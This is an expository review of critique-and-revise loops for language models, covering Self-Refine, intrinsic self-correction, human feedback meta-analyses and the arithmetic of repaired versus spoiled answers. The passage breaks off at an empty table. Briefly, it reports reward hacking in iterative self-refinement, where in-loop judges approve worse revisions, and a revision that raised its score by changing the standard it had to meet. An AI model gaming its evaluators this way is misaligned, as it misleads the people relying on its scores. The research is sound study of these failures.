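# When critique-and-revise loops make language model outputs worse

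## What a critique-and-revise loop is and how it can fail

In a critique-and-revise loop, a language model writes a draft, a critic comments on it, and a model rewrites the draft using the comments. The cycle can run once or many times. People use such loops for essays, translations, code and mathematical proofs. The usual reasoning is that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces this reasoning through the research. The last version is sometimes better than the first and sometimes worse.

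*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), which gave the procedure its standard form, includes a small example. A model had to invent an acronym for a long title and score each attempt out of 25, with up to five points each for pronunciation, spelling, relation to the title, positive connotation and familiarity. Its first draft, USTACCSF, scored 11. After one round of criticism it produced TACC-SIM, pronounced "tacks-sim", which scored 17. The second round produced TACCSF, and the total fell to 12, with pronunciation dropping from 4 points to 1 and spelling from 4 to 2. A third round produced TACC-SIMF, which scored 17 again. The model gave all of these scores itself, so a human reader might not agree with them.

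### The parts of a loop

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it, a fragment at a time. The prompt is the text that a person or another program supplies to direct the model. The context is everything the model takes as input at a given moment, which includes the prompt and may include earlier drafts and comments. Nothing from a previous round affects the next one unless it is in the context.

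The writer produces the first draft, the critic comments on it, the reviser rewrites it, and the judge gives a score or a verdict. Pan, Saxon and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, compare the writer to a patient, the critic to a doctor and the revision to a treatment. This comparison makes the usual arrangement sound better than it is, because in many loops one model fills every role and only the prompt changes.

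Designers also have to choose what goes into each role's context. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes Rethlas, a theorem-proving system whose writer keeps its whole history, including dead ends. Its critic starts afresh with every submission and receives only the proof and its references. The critic returns a list of critical errors, a list of gaps and some hints for repair, and the loop runs until both lists are empty. Keeping the history can reduce accuracy, at least for some models. In an experiment in *Contextual Drag* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy gradually declined as it revised answers with its earlier attempts in the context. Taking the majority answer among independent attempts by the same model gave steadily better results.

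### Self-Refine

Self-Refine uses one model, M, and three prompts: W for writing, F for feedback and R for revising. Most of the prompts contain a few worked examples. For a task x, the procedure runs as follows.

1. The model writes a first draft: y₀ = M(W, x).
2. The model comments on the current draft: fₜ = M(F, x, yₜ). The worked examples steer it towards comments that point at a particular phrase or line and propose a concrete change.
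3. If the stopping rule applies, the loop ends and returns yₜ. The rule is either a fixed number of rounds or a signal in the comments, such as a high enough score.
4. Otherwise the model rewrites the draft, yₜ₊₁ = M(R, x, y₀, f₀, …, yₜ, fₜ), and the procedure goes back to step 2.

The critic gets only the newest draft, while the reviser gets all the earlier drafts and comments, which should help it avoid repeating a mistake. In one demonstration, the draft was a program that added the numbers from 1 to n one at a time. The comment called this brute force and proposed the formula n(n+1)/2, and the revised program used it.

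Madaan and colleagues generally allowed at most four rounds, and they did not always return the last version. For acronyms, they returned the version with the highest score, which protects against a late mistake like TACCSF. For dialogue, they returned the highest-scoring revision and excluded the first draft, even if it was better.

They tried the procedure on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, among the strongest models of early 2023 and long since superseded, and put the improvement at 5 to 40 percentage points. The GPT-4 results were these:

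| Task | What the percentage measures | First draft | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | How often a language model preferred this version | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Replying in a dialogue | How often a language model preferred this version | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Inventing an acronym | How often a language model preferred this version | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Making code readable | Variables with suitable names, as counted by GPT-4 | 27.4 | 56.2 |
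| Making code faster | Programs that the model managed to optimise | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Writing text that uses 20 to 30 given concepts | Concepts covered | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Solving school mathematics problems | Problems solved | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The headline range is only approximate, since GPT-4 gained 49.2 points on dialogue and none of the three models gained more than 0.2 on mathematics. It matters more that a language model supplied the scores on four of the seven tasks. One measure, the use of suitable variable names, covers only part of readability. Human judges checked 150 examples from each of the three preference tasks. They preferred the revised version to the first draft by 75% to 21% for sentiment, 48% to 20% for dialogue and 45% to 12% for acronyms, and called the rest ties. The judges did not know which version was which, but they had invented the method.

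*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that at least some of the gain on the concept-covering task came from a requirement that was not made clear until the feedback step. The writing prompt did not clearly say that the text had to use all the concepts, whereas the feedback prompt asked which ones were missing. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement into the writing prompt, first drafts from a version of ChatGPT covered 81.8% of the concepts, compared with the 67.0% that ChatGPT had reached with the loop in the original work. Running the loop on these better drafts lowered coverage to 75.1%.

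A loop also uses more model calls than a single draft, so some of its gain might come from the extra attempts alone. Madaan and colleagues tested this by comparing one refined ChatGPT output with four unrefined ones, and people still preferred the refined one. But *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a more recent study of code, compared several techniques using the same number of model calls for each. Generating independent programs and keeping the one that a ranking program placed highest did as well as self-refinement or better in at least 13 of 16 comparisons, on measures that the ranking program did not use.

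### Where the feedback comes from

Self-correction is revision in which the model gets no outside information about whether its draft is right, as in the acronym loop. Huang and colleagues call this intrinsic self-correction. Kamoi and colleagues use "self-correction" more broadly, for any revision of a model's output by a language model at the time of use, with or without tools. This difference probably explains some of the apparent disagreement in the literature.

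External feedback is information that the model did not produce, such as an error message from running a program, a passage from Wikipedia, or an expert's comment. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used exact feedback from a small program that counted the words in a paragraph and reported the current length, the target, the number of words to add or delete, and any missing required phrases.

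Surveys define "external" feedback differently. Pan and colleagues count a separately trained model as an external source, while Liu, Bai and colleagues, in *A Survey on the Feedback Mechanism of LLM-based AI Agents*, put multi-agent conversations and human comments in their own categories. A critic that is a copy of the writer, or a closely related model, is hard to classify because its comments may add nothing that the writer lacked. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies circularity as the main difficulty with self-critique: if the critic shares the writer's blind spots, self-correction gets worse, and no amount of internal feedback will supply a fact that the model does not have.

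Oracle feedback uses the known correct answer. Huang and colleagues tested a version in which they compared each answer with the answer key and stopped the loop as soon as the answer was right. GPT-3.5's accuracy on five-option commonsense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. This loop cannot spoil a right answer, because it never revises one. Luck also raises the score, because the model can choose again after every wrong choice. Kamoi and colleagues call these setups unrealistic, because a user who had the answer key would have little need of the model. When Huang and colleagues removed the key, accuracy fell below that of the first drafts, which was one of the first negative results on self-correction.

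The mathematics task in Self-Refine shows a milder form of the same contrast. GPT-3.5 gained nothing when it revised using its own comments, but gained 4.8 points when the answer key decided which solutions to revise. The comments were seldom useful because in 94% of cases ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good.

### Three senses of "worse"

A critique-and-revise loop can turn a right answer into a wrong one. In an example from Huang and colleagues, GPT-3.5 was asked how much a man spends on yogurt in 30 days if he eats two a day and they are sold at four for $5.00. It correctly answered $75. The next prompt, "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", implied that there were problems to find. The model correctly worked out that a pack of four lasts two days and that the yogurt costs $2.50 a day. It then multiplied the daily cost by the number of packs, 15,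 instead of the number of days, and got $37.50.

*Independent readers rate the text lower.* An essay has no answer key, so somebody has to judge it, preferably somebody outside the loop. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) observed in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* that judges inside a loop can approve revisions that human readers find no better or even worse. *Writing as a testbed for open ended agents* (2025) followed documents through ten revision steps by Gemini, Claude and GPT models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet applied its own suggested edits correctly, but it inserted so much material that the text often became a different kind of document, and users' ratings fell. Larger deletions were associated with higher ratings.

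*The revision meets its stated goal and damages something else.* Pan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a loop revised tweets to attract more engagement and made them more toxic. Kadam tested loops that revised code using feedback from a static analyser, a program that lists likely faults in code without running it. The loops reduced the number of listed faults, but a judge rated the resulting code lower for every model. On HumanEval+, a test of whether programs work, the share of correct programs fell by as much as 9.94 points. That figure may overstate the harm, because HumanEval+ was probably in the models' training data and no such loss appeared on newer contest problems. This kind of damage is hard to assess because few studies look for it. Only 70 of the 628 studies that Kadam reviewed measured any quality besides the one they set out to improve.

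These senses can overlap. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025) put ten programs through ten rounds of "improvement" under each of four kinds of prompt, and security flaws often seemed to increase. The increase was a side effect when the prompt asked for some other quality, but it also happened when the prompt asked for better security, in which case the revision failed at its task.

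### Two puzzles

Loops that look alike can give opposite results. The prompt that turned $75 into $37.50 also led the same model to correct a wrong answer. The problem was to find the cost of gift bags at $2 each for 16 invited guests, allowing 0.75 of a bag per guest because a quarter of them would not come. GPT-3.5 allowed for the absent guests twice and answered $18. When asked to find problems with its answer, it changed the answer to $24, which is correct. Its criticism was muddled, though. It rejected the figure of 0.75 bags per guest, which is given in the problem, and then derived the same figure another way.

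The same contrast appears on a larger scale. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes a loop of checking and refining that helped models solve five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, far more than the same models solved without it. According to *Turing Agent* (2026), mathematical agents are increasingly built around repeated proof, critique and revision. Yet correct feedback evidently does not guarantee success. When Jiang and colleagues gave 19 models the same loop, with complete and correct feedback and up to eight revisions, average success rates ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

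It is also unclear whether a higher score means a better text. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) summarises a study of nine models in literary translation, which found that refinement mostly improves fluency, style and terminology. Its effect on adequacy, or faithfulness to the original, is smaller and less reliable. A judge that scores mainly on fluency would therefore record an improvement where a bilingual reader might not see one.

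Madaan and colleagues' Self-Refine prompts include a worked example to show the model how to revise an acronym. The revision changes the title from "Computer Science Conference and Education" to "Computer Science Conference and Learning Experience", and the acronym from CSCE to CSCLE. The total score rises from 20 to 23. All three points come from familiarity, which goes from 2 to 5 even though the comment next to the 5 is that CSCLE "is not a well-known acronym".

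## The meta-analysis of feedback to people

Feedback to people has a mixed record too, although psychologists were slow to recognise it. In the early twentieth century Edward Thorndike argued that news of success works as a reward and news of failure as a punishment, so both should improve performance. In 1956 the psychologist Ammons reviewed 50 years of research and concluded that knowing how well one is doing increases both learning and motivation. In *Feedback Interventions* (1998), the management researchers Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi point out that Ammons left out results that didn't fit this conclusion. For example, a mechanical device that immediately showed students whether their answers in a multiple-choice exam were right usually helped them learn but hindered the learning of Russian vocabulary, and Ammons mentioned only the benefit.

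*The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) is a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of the results of many studies. Feedback helped on average, but in more than a third of the comparisons, people who received it did worse than people who did not. Kluger and DeNisi also proposed a theory to explain why feedback helped in some cases and hurt in others.

### Choosing and combining the studies

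Kluger and DeNisi defined a feedback intervention as an outside agent deliberately telling people something about their performance on a task. A teacher's comments on an essay qualify. The definition excludes some of what people ordinarily call feedback, such as information they seek out for themselves or get directly from the task, like seeing a tennis ball land out.

They found about 3,000 papers and kept 131. To qualify, a study needed a group that received feedback and no other treatment, a comparison group that received no feedback, a measure of performance, at least ten participants, and enough statistics to calculate an effect. The comparison group is probably the most important requirement, because people often improve with practice even without feedback.

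The 131 papers yielded 607 effects from 12,652 participants. Each effect is the difference between two group means, measured in standard deviations:

d = (mean with feedback − mean without feedback) ÷ standard deviation

The average effect size (d) was 0.41. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who received feedback did better than about 66% of the people who did not. However, 38% of the effects were negative. Each effect compares groups, so this is the share of comparisons with a negative result, not the share of people whom feedback harmed. It also isn't comparable to a corruption rate, which is the share of a model's right answers that revision makes wrong.

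Small studies sometimes give negative results by chance even when a treatment works. To measure the role of chance, Kluger and DeNisi compared the variance of the effects, 0.97, with the 0.09 that sampling error alone would produce. If feedback always had a true effect of 0.41, sampling error would give the measured effects a standard deviation of √0.09, or 0.3, and roughly 9% of them would fall below zero. Subtracting the sampling error from the observed variance leaves 0.88, a standard deviation of about 0.94. If the true effects followed a bell curve with that spread around the same average, about a third of them would be below zero. The real distribution may have a different shape, but chance clearly cannot account for most of the harm.

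### Feedback intervention theory

Kluger and DeNisi called their explanation feedback intervention theory, and described it as preliminary. It makes five assumptions:

1. People regulate their behaviour by comparing feedback with a goal or standard.
2. Goals and standards form a hierarchy.
3. Attention is limited, and a gap between feedback and standard affects behaviour only if it receives attention.
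4. Attention normally rests at a middle level of the hierarchy.
5. Feedback interventions move attention, and so change behaviour.

The hierarchy has three levels. The bottom level is the details of how to do the task, the middle is motivation to do the task as a whole, and the top is concerns that go beyond the task, especially concerns about the self. Telling a student that the second paragraph of an essay contradicts the first directs the student's attention to details. A mark of 60 against a target of 70 directs it to the whole task, and "you are a gifted writer" directs it to the self.

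The central prediction is that feedback becomes less effective as attention moves up the hierarchy, towards the self. In the 1998 article, Kluger and DeNisi argue that this is because thinking about oneself uses up mental resources that the task needs and produces emotional reactions that can interfere with the work. They expect it to hurt performance mainly on complex tasks. On simple tasks, attention to the self might even help, much as an audience tends to improve performance on easy tasks and worsen it on hard ones.

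A person whose performance falls short of the standard can close the gap in four ways. The student with 60 marks can work harder, decide that 60 is good enough, give up the goal, or conclude that the marker is wrong. Only harder work is likely to improve the next essay. People tend to work harder when the goal is clear, they are committed to it, and they believe they can succeed. Positive feedback also has uncertain results, because someone who has beaten the standard may relax or set a higher one.

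### What went with larger and smaller effects

To test the theory, Kluger and DeNisi looked for moderators, which are features of the feedback, task or setting that go with larger or smaller effects. The table gives the mean d for each condition, with the number of effects in brackets. The threat row compares high levels with low ones, and the complexity row compares the most complex quarter of tasks with the simplest quarter.

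| Moderator | Present or high | Absent or low |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback gives the correct solution | 0.43 (114) | 0.25 (197) |
| Feedback shows progress since the last trial | 0.55 (50) | 0.28 (380) |
| Feedback aims to discourage | −0.14 (49) | 0.33 (388) |
| Feedback contains praise | 0.09 (80) | 0.34 (358) |
| Threat to self-esteem | 0.08 (102) | 0.47 (170) |
| Goal setting accompanies the feedback | 0.51 (37) | 0.30 (373) |
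| Task complexity | 0.03 (107) | 0.55 (114) |

The theory best explains the results for praise and threat. Feedback had almost no average benefit when accompanied by either, even though they seem like opposites. The theory predicts a weak effect for both because they are self-directed cues, which turn attention from the task to the person performing it, whereas a simple theory of reward and punishment doesn't predict this.

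The averages for praise and threat are still slightly above zero. They help explain why feedback often achieves little, but they explain less well why it does harm in 38% of comparisons. The only negative average in the table is for feedback meant to discourage, which is predictable without a theory of attention. The largest difference in the table, for task complexity, is 0.52, while the standard deviation across all 607 effects is close to 1. Most of the variation must therefore come from something else, or from combinations of features that a table of this kind cannot show.

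The rows on correct solutions and progress suggest that feedback works better when it tells people something they can use. Goal setting probably works by making the standard clear. Kluger and DeNisi recommend combining feedback with goals that people already have, because this should keep attention on the task. They warn that without clear goals, the recipient may pursue a different aim from the one the feedback giver intended.

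The table omits feedback sign, which is whether the feedback reports performance above or below the standard. Sign seemed to matter at first, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after Kluger and DeNisi removed one laboratory's studies. The 131 papers contributed between four and five effects each on average, so a laboratory with several papers could contribute many. Laboratories also tend to reuse their tasks and their ways of telling people that they have failed. Many effects from one laboratory can therefore amount to a single result counted many times, and if that result is extreme, it can shift the average for a whole category.

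Success and failure feel so different that it still needs explaining why the sign of feedback, positive or negative, has no simple effect on performance. Kluger and DeNisi suggest that feedback sets off two kinds of reaction. The better the news, the more pleasant people find it and the more their thoughts wander from the task. Arousal and thoughts about the task depend on how far the result is from the standard, so results far above and far below it can have similar effects. These reactions may affect performance in different ways. For example, pleasant feelings might help with creative work, while arousal might hinder it. Kluger and DeNisi offer this as a first explanation for others to test.

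### Weaknesses in the evidence

The moderator analysis compares different studies, which were not randomly assigned to their conditions, so experiments that used praise may also have differed from the rest in their tasks, participants or procedures. The moderators were also correlated, which makes their contributions hard to separate. For instance, if threatening feedback occurs more often with complex tasks, the rows for threat and complexity may partly describe the same experiments.

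The complexity result looks large in the table but was only marginally significant. Kluger and DeNisi found in general that the effects of feedback depended on the kind of task, but they admit they have no theory that separates one kind from another. They could not identify, for example, which features make feedback on tennis work differently from feedback on managing employees.

A single measure of performance can also conceal opposite effects. The meta-analysis describes a student's thesis in which participants picked the odd one out of three lights by releasing one key and then touching the target. With an experimenter sitting beside them, people moved to the target faster but took slightly longer to react. The delay was not statistically significant, so the example illustrates the possibility more than it supports it.

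The most serious gap is that the meta-analysis never measured attention directly, although the theory depends on it. Kluger and DeNisi used the content of the feedback to infer where people's attention went. They write that praise and destructive criticism are "likely to direct attention to the self", which is reasonable, but the weak results for praise could have other causes. Praise may contain little information, or people may take it to mean that they have done enough.

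Recent work has not necessarily closed this gap. *Examining the relationship between supervisory feedback characteristics and employee feedback processing* (Zyberaj, 2026) combined 24 studies of how employees respond to feedback from supervisors. Supervisor credibility and feedback quality were among the features most strongly associated with a favourable response. Zyberaj uses feedback intervention theory to interpret the results but does not test it. The outcomes also cover only whether employees accept the feedback and intend to act on it, not whether they perform better. Kluger and DeNisi had criticised Ammons for a similar leap, from people liking feedback to feedback improving their performance.

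### Later meta-analyses

*The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020) combined 994 effects from 435 education studies with about 61,000 participants. The average effect was d = 0.55, and 17% of the effects were negative. Removing 35 extreme values lowered the average to 0.48. Some of these values came from an earlier review of music as a reward, which reported effects as large as 11.98 for one mathematics experiment. Wisniewski and colleagues could not work out how the reviewer had calculated them.

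The share of negative effects is less than half of Kluger and DeNisi's 38%, but this does not show that the older figure was wrong. Wisniewski and colleagues left out studies outside education. They also included studies that tested the same students before and after feedback with no comparison group, so any improvement from practice or ordinary teaching counted as an effect of feedback. Those studies had an average effect of 0.63. Controlled studies averaged 0.42, very close to Kluger and DeNisi's 0.41.

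Unfavourable results may also be missing. Effects averaged 0.49 in journal articles and 0.36 in dissertations. Small studies with unusually large effects were overrepresented among the journal articles but not the dissertations, which often happens when failures go unpublished.

The agreement between the two meta-analyses is not independent confirmation, because Wisniewski and colleagues reused the educational part of Kluger and DeNisi's data. Much of the rest of their data is also old. The median publication year is 1985, and only 15% of the effects come from studies published in the 15 years before the analysis.

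Wisniewski and colleagues add most on the content of feedback. Rewards and punishments, which carry very little information, averaged 0.24 across 39 effects. Corrective feedback, which typically tells students whether they were right and what the correct answer is, averaged 0.46 across 238. What they call high-information feedback, which also helps students monitor their own attention, emotions or motivation as they work, averaged 0.99, though across only 42 effects. Wisniewski and colleagues conclude that students benefit most when they learn what they got wrong, why, and how to avoid it next time.

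This last result fits poorly with a simple version of feedback intervention theory, in which feedback should help less the further it moves from the details of the task. Advice on monitoring one's own work is partly about the person, but it is neither flattering nor threatening, and the educational research that Wisniewski and colleagues build on separates it from comments on personal qualities. Kluger and DeNisi's top level may therefore combine too many things.

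A similar pattern appears in computer-based learning. Clearing House Unterricht's *Lernen in technologiegestützten Lernumgebungen* (2026), a German digest of research on teaching, lists results from a 2023 meta-analysis by Cai and colleagues. The effects use g, a close relative of d:

| Content of the feedback | g | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer is right | 0.23 | 7 |
| The correct answer | 0.36 | 12 |
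| An explanation | 0.69 | 14 |
| Guidance on monitoring one's own thinking | 0.52 | 7 |

Each row has so few studies that the order is more trustworthy than the exact values. Even simple feedback, such as whether an answer is right, still seems to be better than none, according to *A meta-analysis of the effects of context, content, and task factors* (Brummer, de Boer and colleagues, 2024). The meta-analysis found an average effect of 0.41 across 116 interventions with digital feedback.

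The closest human counterpart of a critique-and-revise loop is a person who writes with the help of comments from a program. *Automated feedback and writing* (2023) combined 20 studies of such programs, with 2,828 participants, and found an average effect on writing of 0.55. Without adjusting for how well people wrote beforehand, the estimate would have been 0.77. Comparisons of a model's first and revised drafts already take the quality of the first draft into account.

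Evidence from medicine is less encouraging about the size of the benefit. *Audit and feedback* (Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 292 randomised trials in which health professionals, mostly physicians, received data on their own practice. In the 177 trials that allowed the comparison, feedback led to a median increase of 2.7 percentage points in the share of cases where they followed the desired practice. A quarter of the outcomes stayed the same or got worse. The average increase, weighted towards larger samples, was 6.2 points. Most of the trials combined feedback with something else, such as training or reminders, and trials with more additions tended to show larger effects.

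Ivers and colleagues found larger effects when feedback came with a plan for improvement, which fits Kluger and DeNisi's theory that feedback works by directing attention to the task. But they also found larger effects when feedback compared recipients with their best-performing colleagues. The theory suggests the opposite, because it links comparison with other people to concern about the self. It may matter that a physician can treat a colleague's record as a realistic target and not only as a judgement.

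Professionals who started from a lower level improved more. A physician with a poor prescribing record may know how to prescribe correctly, and has more to gain than one who already does it nearly every time. This need not conflict with Kluger and DeNisi's remark that the people who most need feedback benefit least from it, because they were describing people facing difficult or unfamiliar tasks. Repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects, which Ivers and colleagues had not expected. That result comes from comparing different trials, so it does not prove that repetition makes feedback less useful.

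A review of workplace feedback by Emma Heine, Jeroen Stouten and Robert Liden has reopened the question of whether positive and negative feedback have different effects. *How Effective Leaders Use Feedback to Drive Performance*, from UIC Business at Liden's university, calls it the first comprehensive synthesis of feedback research in nearly 30 years, though this is true only if research in schools is excluded. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Performance feedback* (2025), the review concludes that positive feedback consistently helps, while negative feedback helps only under certain conditions, the most important being a good relationship between supervisor and employee. This is compatible with Kluger and DeNisi's results, which did not show an average difference, because averages can hide such conditions. The importance of the relationship also makes the findings about people harder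 to apply to a program that has no lasting relationship with its critic.

It is now fairly well established that feedback helps on average, but not why its effect varies. The EPPI-Centre, a London group specialising in systematic reviews, also found that feedback raises attainment on average, and it asked for more research on what changes the effect.

### How far the theory could apply to language models

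In *Let Me Teach You*, Borges, Tandon and colleagues (2023) applied this literature to language models. They observed that researchers were designing feedback for models by intuition, and that Self-Refine, which Tandon had also worked on, had compared specific, actionable comments only with generic comments and with no comments. They cited Kluger and DeNisi's 38% figure and three levels of attention, and drew on other educational research to build a framework called FELT, for feedback, errors, learner and task. In this framework, the model is the learner. Its size and training correspond to a student's prior knowledge, and the method of delivering feedback, such as a prompt or further training, corresponds to how a student processes it.

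FELT is a map of what researchers could vary, presented in what Borges and colleagues call an opinion piece, so it is not evidence that models respond to feedback as people do. They caution that the models of the time did not seem capable of the more metacognitive levels of processing, which involve reflection on one's own thinking. That may not hold for current models.

Borges and colleagues also define feedback more broadly than Kluger and DeNisi do, as any task-relevant information that a learner receives from any source, including the learner. Kluger and DeNisi require an outside agent and deliberately excluded feedback that people seek for themselves. A separate critic, whether a person, a program or another model, fits their definition reasonably well, but self-correction does not, because its human equivalent is a writer rereading a draft alone. Kluger and DeNisi's average of 0.41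 and their 38% therefore don't directly indicate how often self-criticism should help or harm.

A critic that is a copy of the writer is harder to classify. The reviser receives every comment as text, whoever wrote it. The research on people cannot settle whether a model revises differently when a comment appears to come from someone else, so that has to be tested on models.

The proposed mechanism is much less likely than the definition to transfer to language models. Kluger and DeNisi say that their account is mostly about motivation and leaves learning aside. It involves commitment to goals, belief in success, limited mental resources and unpleasant feelings. Their meta-analysis gives no reason to attribute any of these to a language model. The word "attention" can mislead here, because in language models it means a calculation of how much each part of the context influences the next piece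 of text, not the limited human capacity that feedback intervention theory describes.

A purely behavioural version of the theory can still be tested by giving a model the same comments with and without praise or a threat and comparing the revisions. Worse revisions after praise would match the human pattern but wouldn't show that the cause is the same. A model trained on human writing might reproduce the way people write after praise without having anything like a self to attend to. Irrelevant text in the context might also make revisions worse regardless of its content, so a good experiment would include neutral remarks of the same length.

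The findings about information apply more easily to language models, because they do not depend on feelings. An explanation of an error gives any reviser, person or program, more to use than a statement that the error exists. Kluger and DeNisi's advice about clear goals closely resembles a result from the concept-covering task, where Huang and colleagues got much better first drafts by stating the requirement in the writing prompt.

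The figures themselves have no such parallel. In the human research, the correct solution usually helps if people learn something from it that they can use on a later problem. A model that receives the solution, which is the most extreme form of oracle feedback, can copy it into the revised answer without learning anything for the next problem.

The four ways of closing a gap are useful for describing what revisions do, without assuming anything about motives. A model can repair the draft, defend it against the criticism, stop trying to meet the requirement, or change the standard. The acronym example in the Self-Refine prompts changed the standard by altering the title that the acronym was supposed to fit. A judge that looks only at the new acronym and its score could easily miss the change.

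Kluger and DeNisi insisted on a comparison group, and studies of models need one for almost the same reason. Extra attempts can improve a model's results, much as practice can improve a person's. To isolate the effect of the criticism, researchers have to return some drafts to the model with only a request to try again.

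## The arithmetic of repaired and spoiled answers

Revision repairs some answers and spoils others, and an average score shows only the net change. On tasks with right and wrong answers, researchers can count the repaired and spoiled answers separately. These counts explain much of the mixed results, including why the same revision habits can help a model that is often wrong and hurt one that is usually right.

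### One round of revision

Let p be the share of a model's answers that are right before revision. The correction rate, c, is the share of the wrong answers that revision makes right, and the corruption rate, γ, is the share of the right answers that it makes wrong. Wrong answers make up 1 − p of the total, so repairs add (1 − p)c to accuracy. Right answers make up p, so spoiled answers subtract pγ. Therefore:

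change in accuracy = (1 − p)c − pγ

This is an accounting identity, so it holds exactly for any set of questions scored before and after revision, however the answers were revised. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an equivalent formula that uses the share of right answers a model keeps, 1 − γ.

Revision breaks even when repairs and losses are equal, (1 − p)c = pγ, which means:

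c = γp/(1 − p)

The multiplier p/(1 − p) is the number of right answers for every wrong one. It grows quickly as accuracy rises, because there are more answers to spoil and fewer to repair. With a corruption rate of 2%, the break-even points are as follows:

| Initial accuracy | Right answers per wrong answer | Correction rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2% |
| 75% | 3 | 6% |
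| 90% | 9 | 18% |
| 95% | 19 | 38% |
| 98% | 49 | 98% |

A model that starts at 99% accuracy will end up less accurate at this corruption rate, even if it repairs every mistake. The same is true of a model that starts at 95% if its corruption rate is above 1/19, or about 5.3%.

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports two results that show how much the effect of self-correction depends on initial accuracy. In both, the model repaired 35.0% of its wrong answers. Llama-3.1-70B started at 89.3% accuracy on yes-or-no questions about short passages. It spoiled only 5.4% of its right answers, but that meant 159 spoiled and 122 repaired, so its accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B started at 17.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with 1,089 wrong answers to repair and only 230 right ones to spoil. Its accuracy rose by 25.5 points even though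 it spoiled 19.1% of its right answers.

The identity applies only when each answer is graded pass or fail. Tests can grade a program this way, but an essay needs someone to set a pass mark, and the identity then doesn't count any change in quality that doesn't cross that mark.

### Repeated rounds

Now suppose that the loop runs many times and that c and γ stay the same. If pₜ is the accuracy after t rounds, the next round keeps a share 1 − γ of the right answers and repairs a share c of the wrong ones:

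pₜ₊₁ = pₜ(1 − γ) + (1 − pₜ)c = c + (1 − c − γ)pₜ

Accuracy stops changing at the level L where repairs and losses balance, (1 − L)c = Lγ. Solving for L gives the limit:

L = c/(c + γ)

Subtracting L from both sides of the previous equation gives pₜ₊₁ − L = (1 − c − γ)(pₜ − L), and so:

pₜ = L + (1 − c − γ)ᵗ(p₀ − L)

If c + γ is between 0 and 1, as it usually is, each round moves accuracy a fraction c + γ of the remaining distance to the limit. The limit does not depend on the initial accuracy, but accuracy rises if it starts below the limit and falls if it starts above.

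Take a correction rate of 20% and a corruption rate of 2%. Of 1,000 answers, a model that starts at 80% has 200 wrong and 800 right. It repairs 40, spoils 16 and rises to 82.4%. A model that starts at 95% repairs 10 of its 50 wrong answers, spoils 19 of its 950 right ones and falls to 94.1%. Both approach 0.20/0.22, or 90.9%:

| Rounds | Start at 80% | Start at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.4% | 94.1% |
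| 2 | 84.3% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| 10 | 90.0% | 91.3% |

Answers keep changing even after accuracy levels off. At the limit, each round still repairs about 18 answers in 1,000 and spoils another 18. In this model, where the rates are constant, accuracy cannot rise for a few rounds and then fall. If measured accuracy does so by more than chance would explain, the rates must have changed.

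Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived and tested this limit in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. They estimated the rates from one round, predicted accuracy for the next few, and then ran five rounds in which they repeated the question and showed the model its latest answer. The predictions closely matched the measured accuracy for the combinations of model and task they tried. When they varied the initial accuracy of Llama3-8B from 0% to 100%, its final accuracy was about the same each time. On GSM8K, the prompt "Are you sure?" lowered the limit below the initial accuracy, so accuracy fell towards it. With oracle feedback, the corruption rate is zero and the limit is 100%.

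Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkovScale*, derived the same limit and compared it with the accuracy one model reached on five sets of mathematics problems. The average difference was 2.88 percentage points.

The limit depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so a model that repairs few mistakes can have a high limit if it spoils even fewer right answers. The table applies the formula to rates that Yang and colleagues measured on GSM8K in their earlier paper:

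| Model | Initial accuracy | c | γ | Accuracy after one round | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 71.0% | 44.9% | 8.3% | 78.1% | 84.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6% | 23.9% | 3.2% | 92.1% | 88.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.7% | 7.5% | 0.1% | 95.9% | 98.7% |

Qwen2.5-72B has the highest limit and the lowest correction rate. It would approach the limit slowly, closing less than 8% of the gap each round. The limit is also uncertain because the corruption rate is near 0.1%, where a small error would change the limit noticeably.

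Yang and colleagues call the limit an upper bound, but GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy starts above it and falls toward it. Their claim that the theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction" goes too far, because the limit depends on the model, task and prompt. They themselves suggest trying several prompts and keeping the one with the highest limit.

### Counting both kinds of change

Measuring the two rates requires scoring the same answers before and after revision, by the same rule. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, calls this a paired audit. Total scores alone don't determine either rate. In an experiment by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4 fell from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183. It could have spoiled eight and repaired none, or spoiled 17 and repaired all nine of its mistakes.

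In Reitich's main example, two small models took turns as the helper on the same 500 arithmetic problems. The helper supplied a worked solution, and the other model solved the problem again with that solution in its context.

| Model answering | Model helping | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
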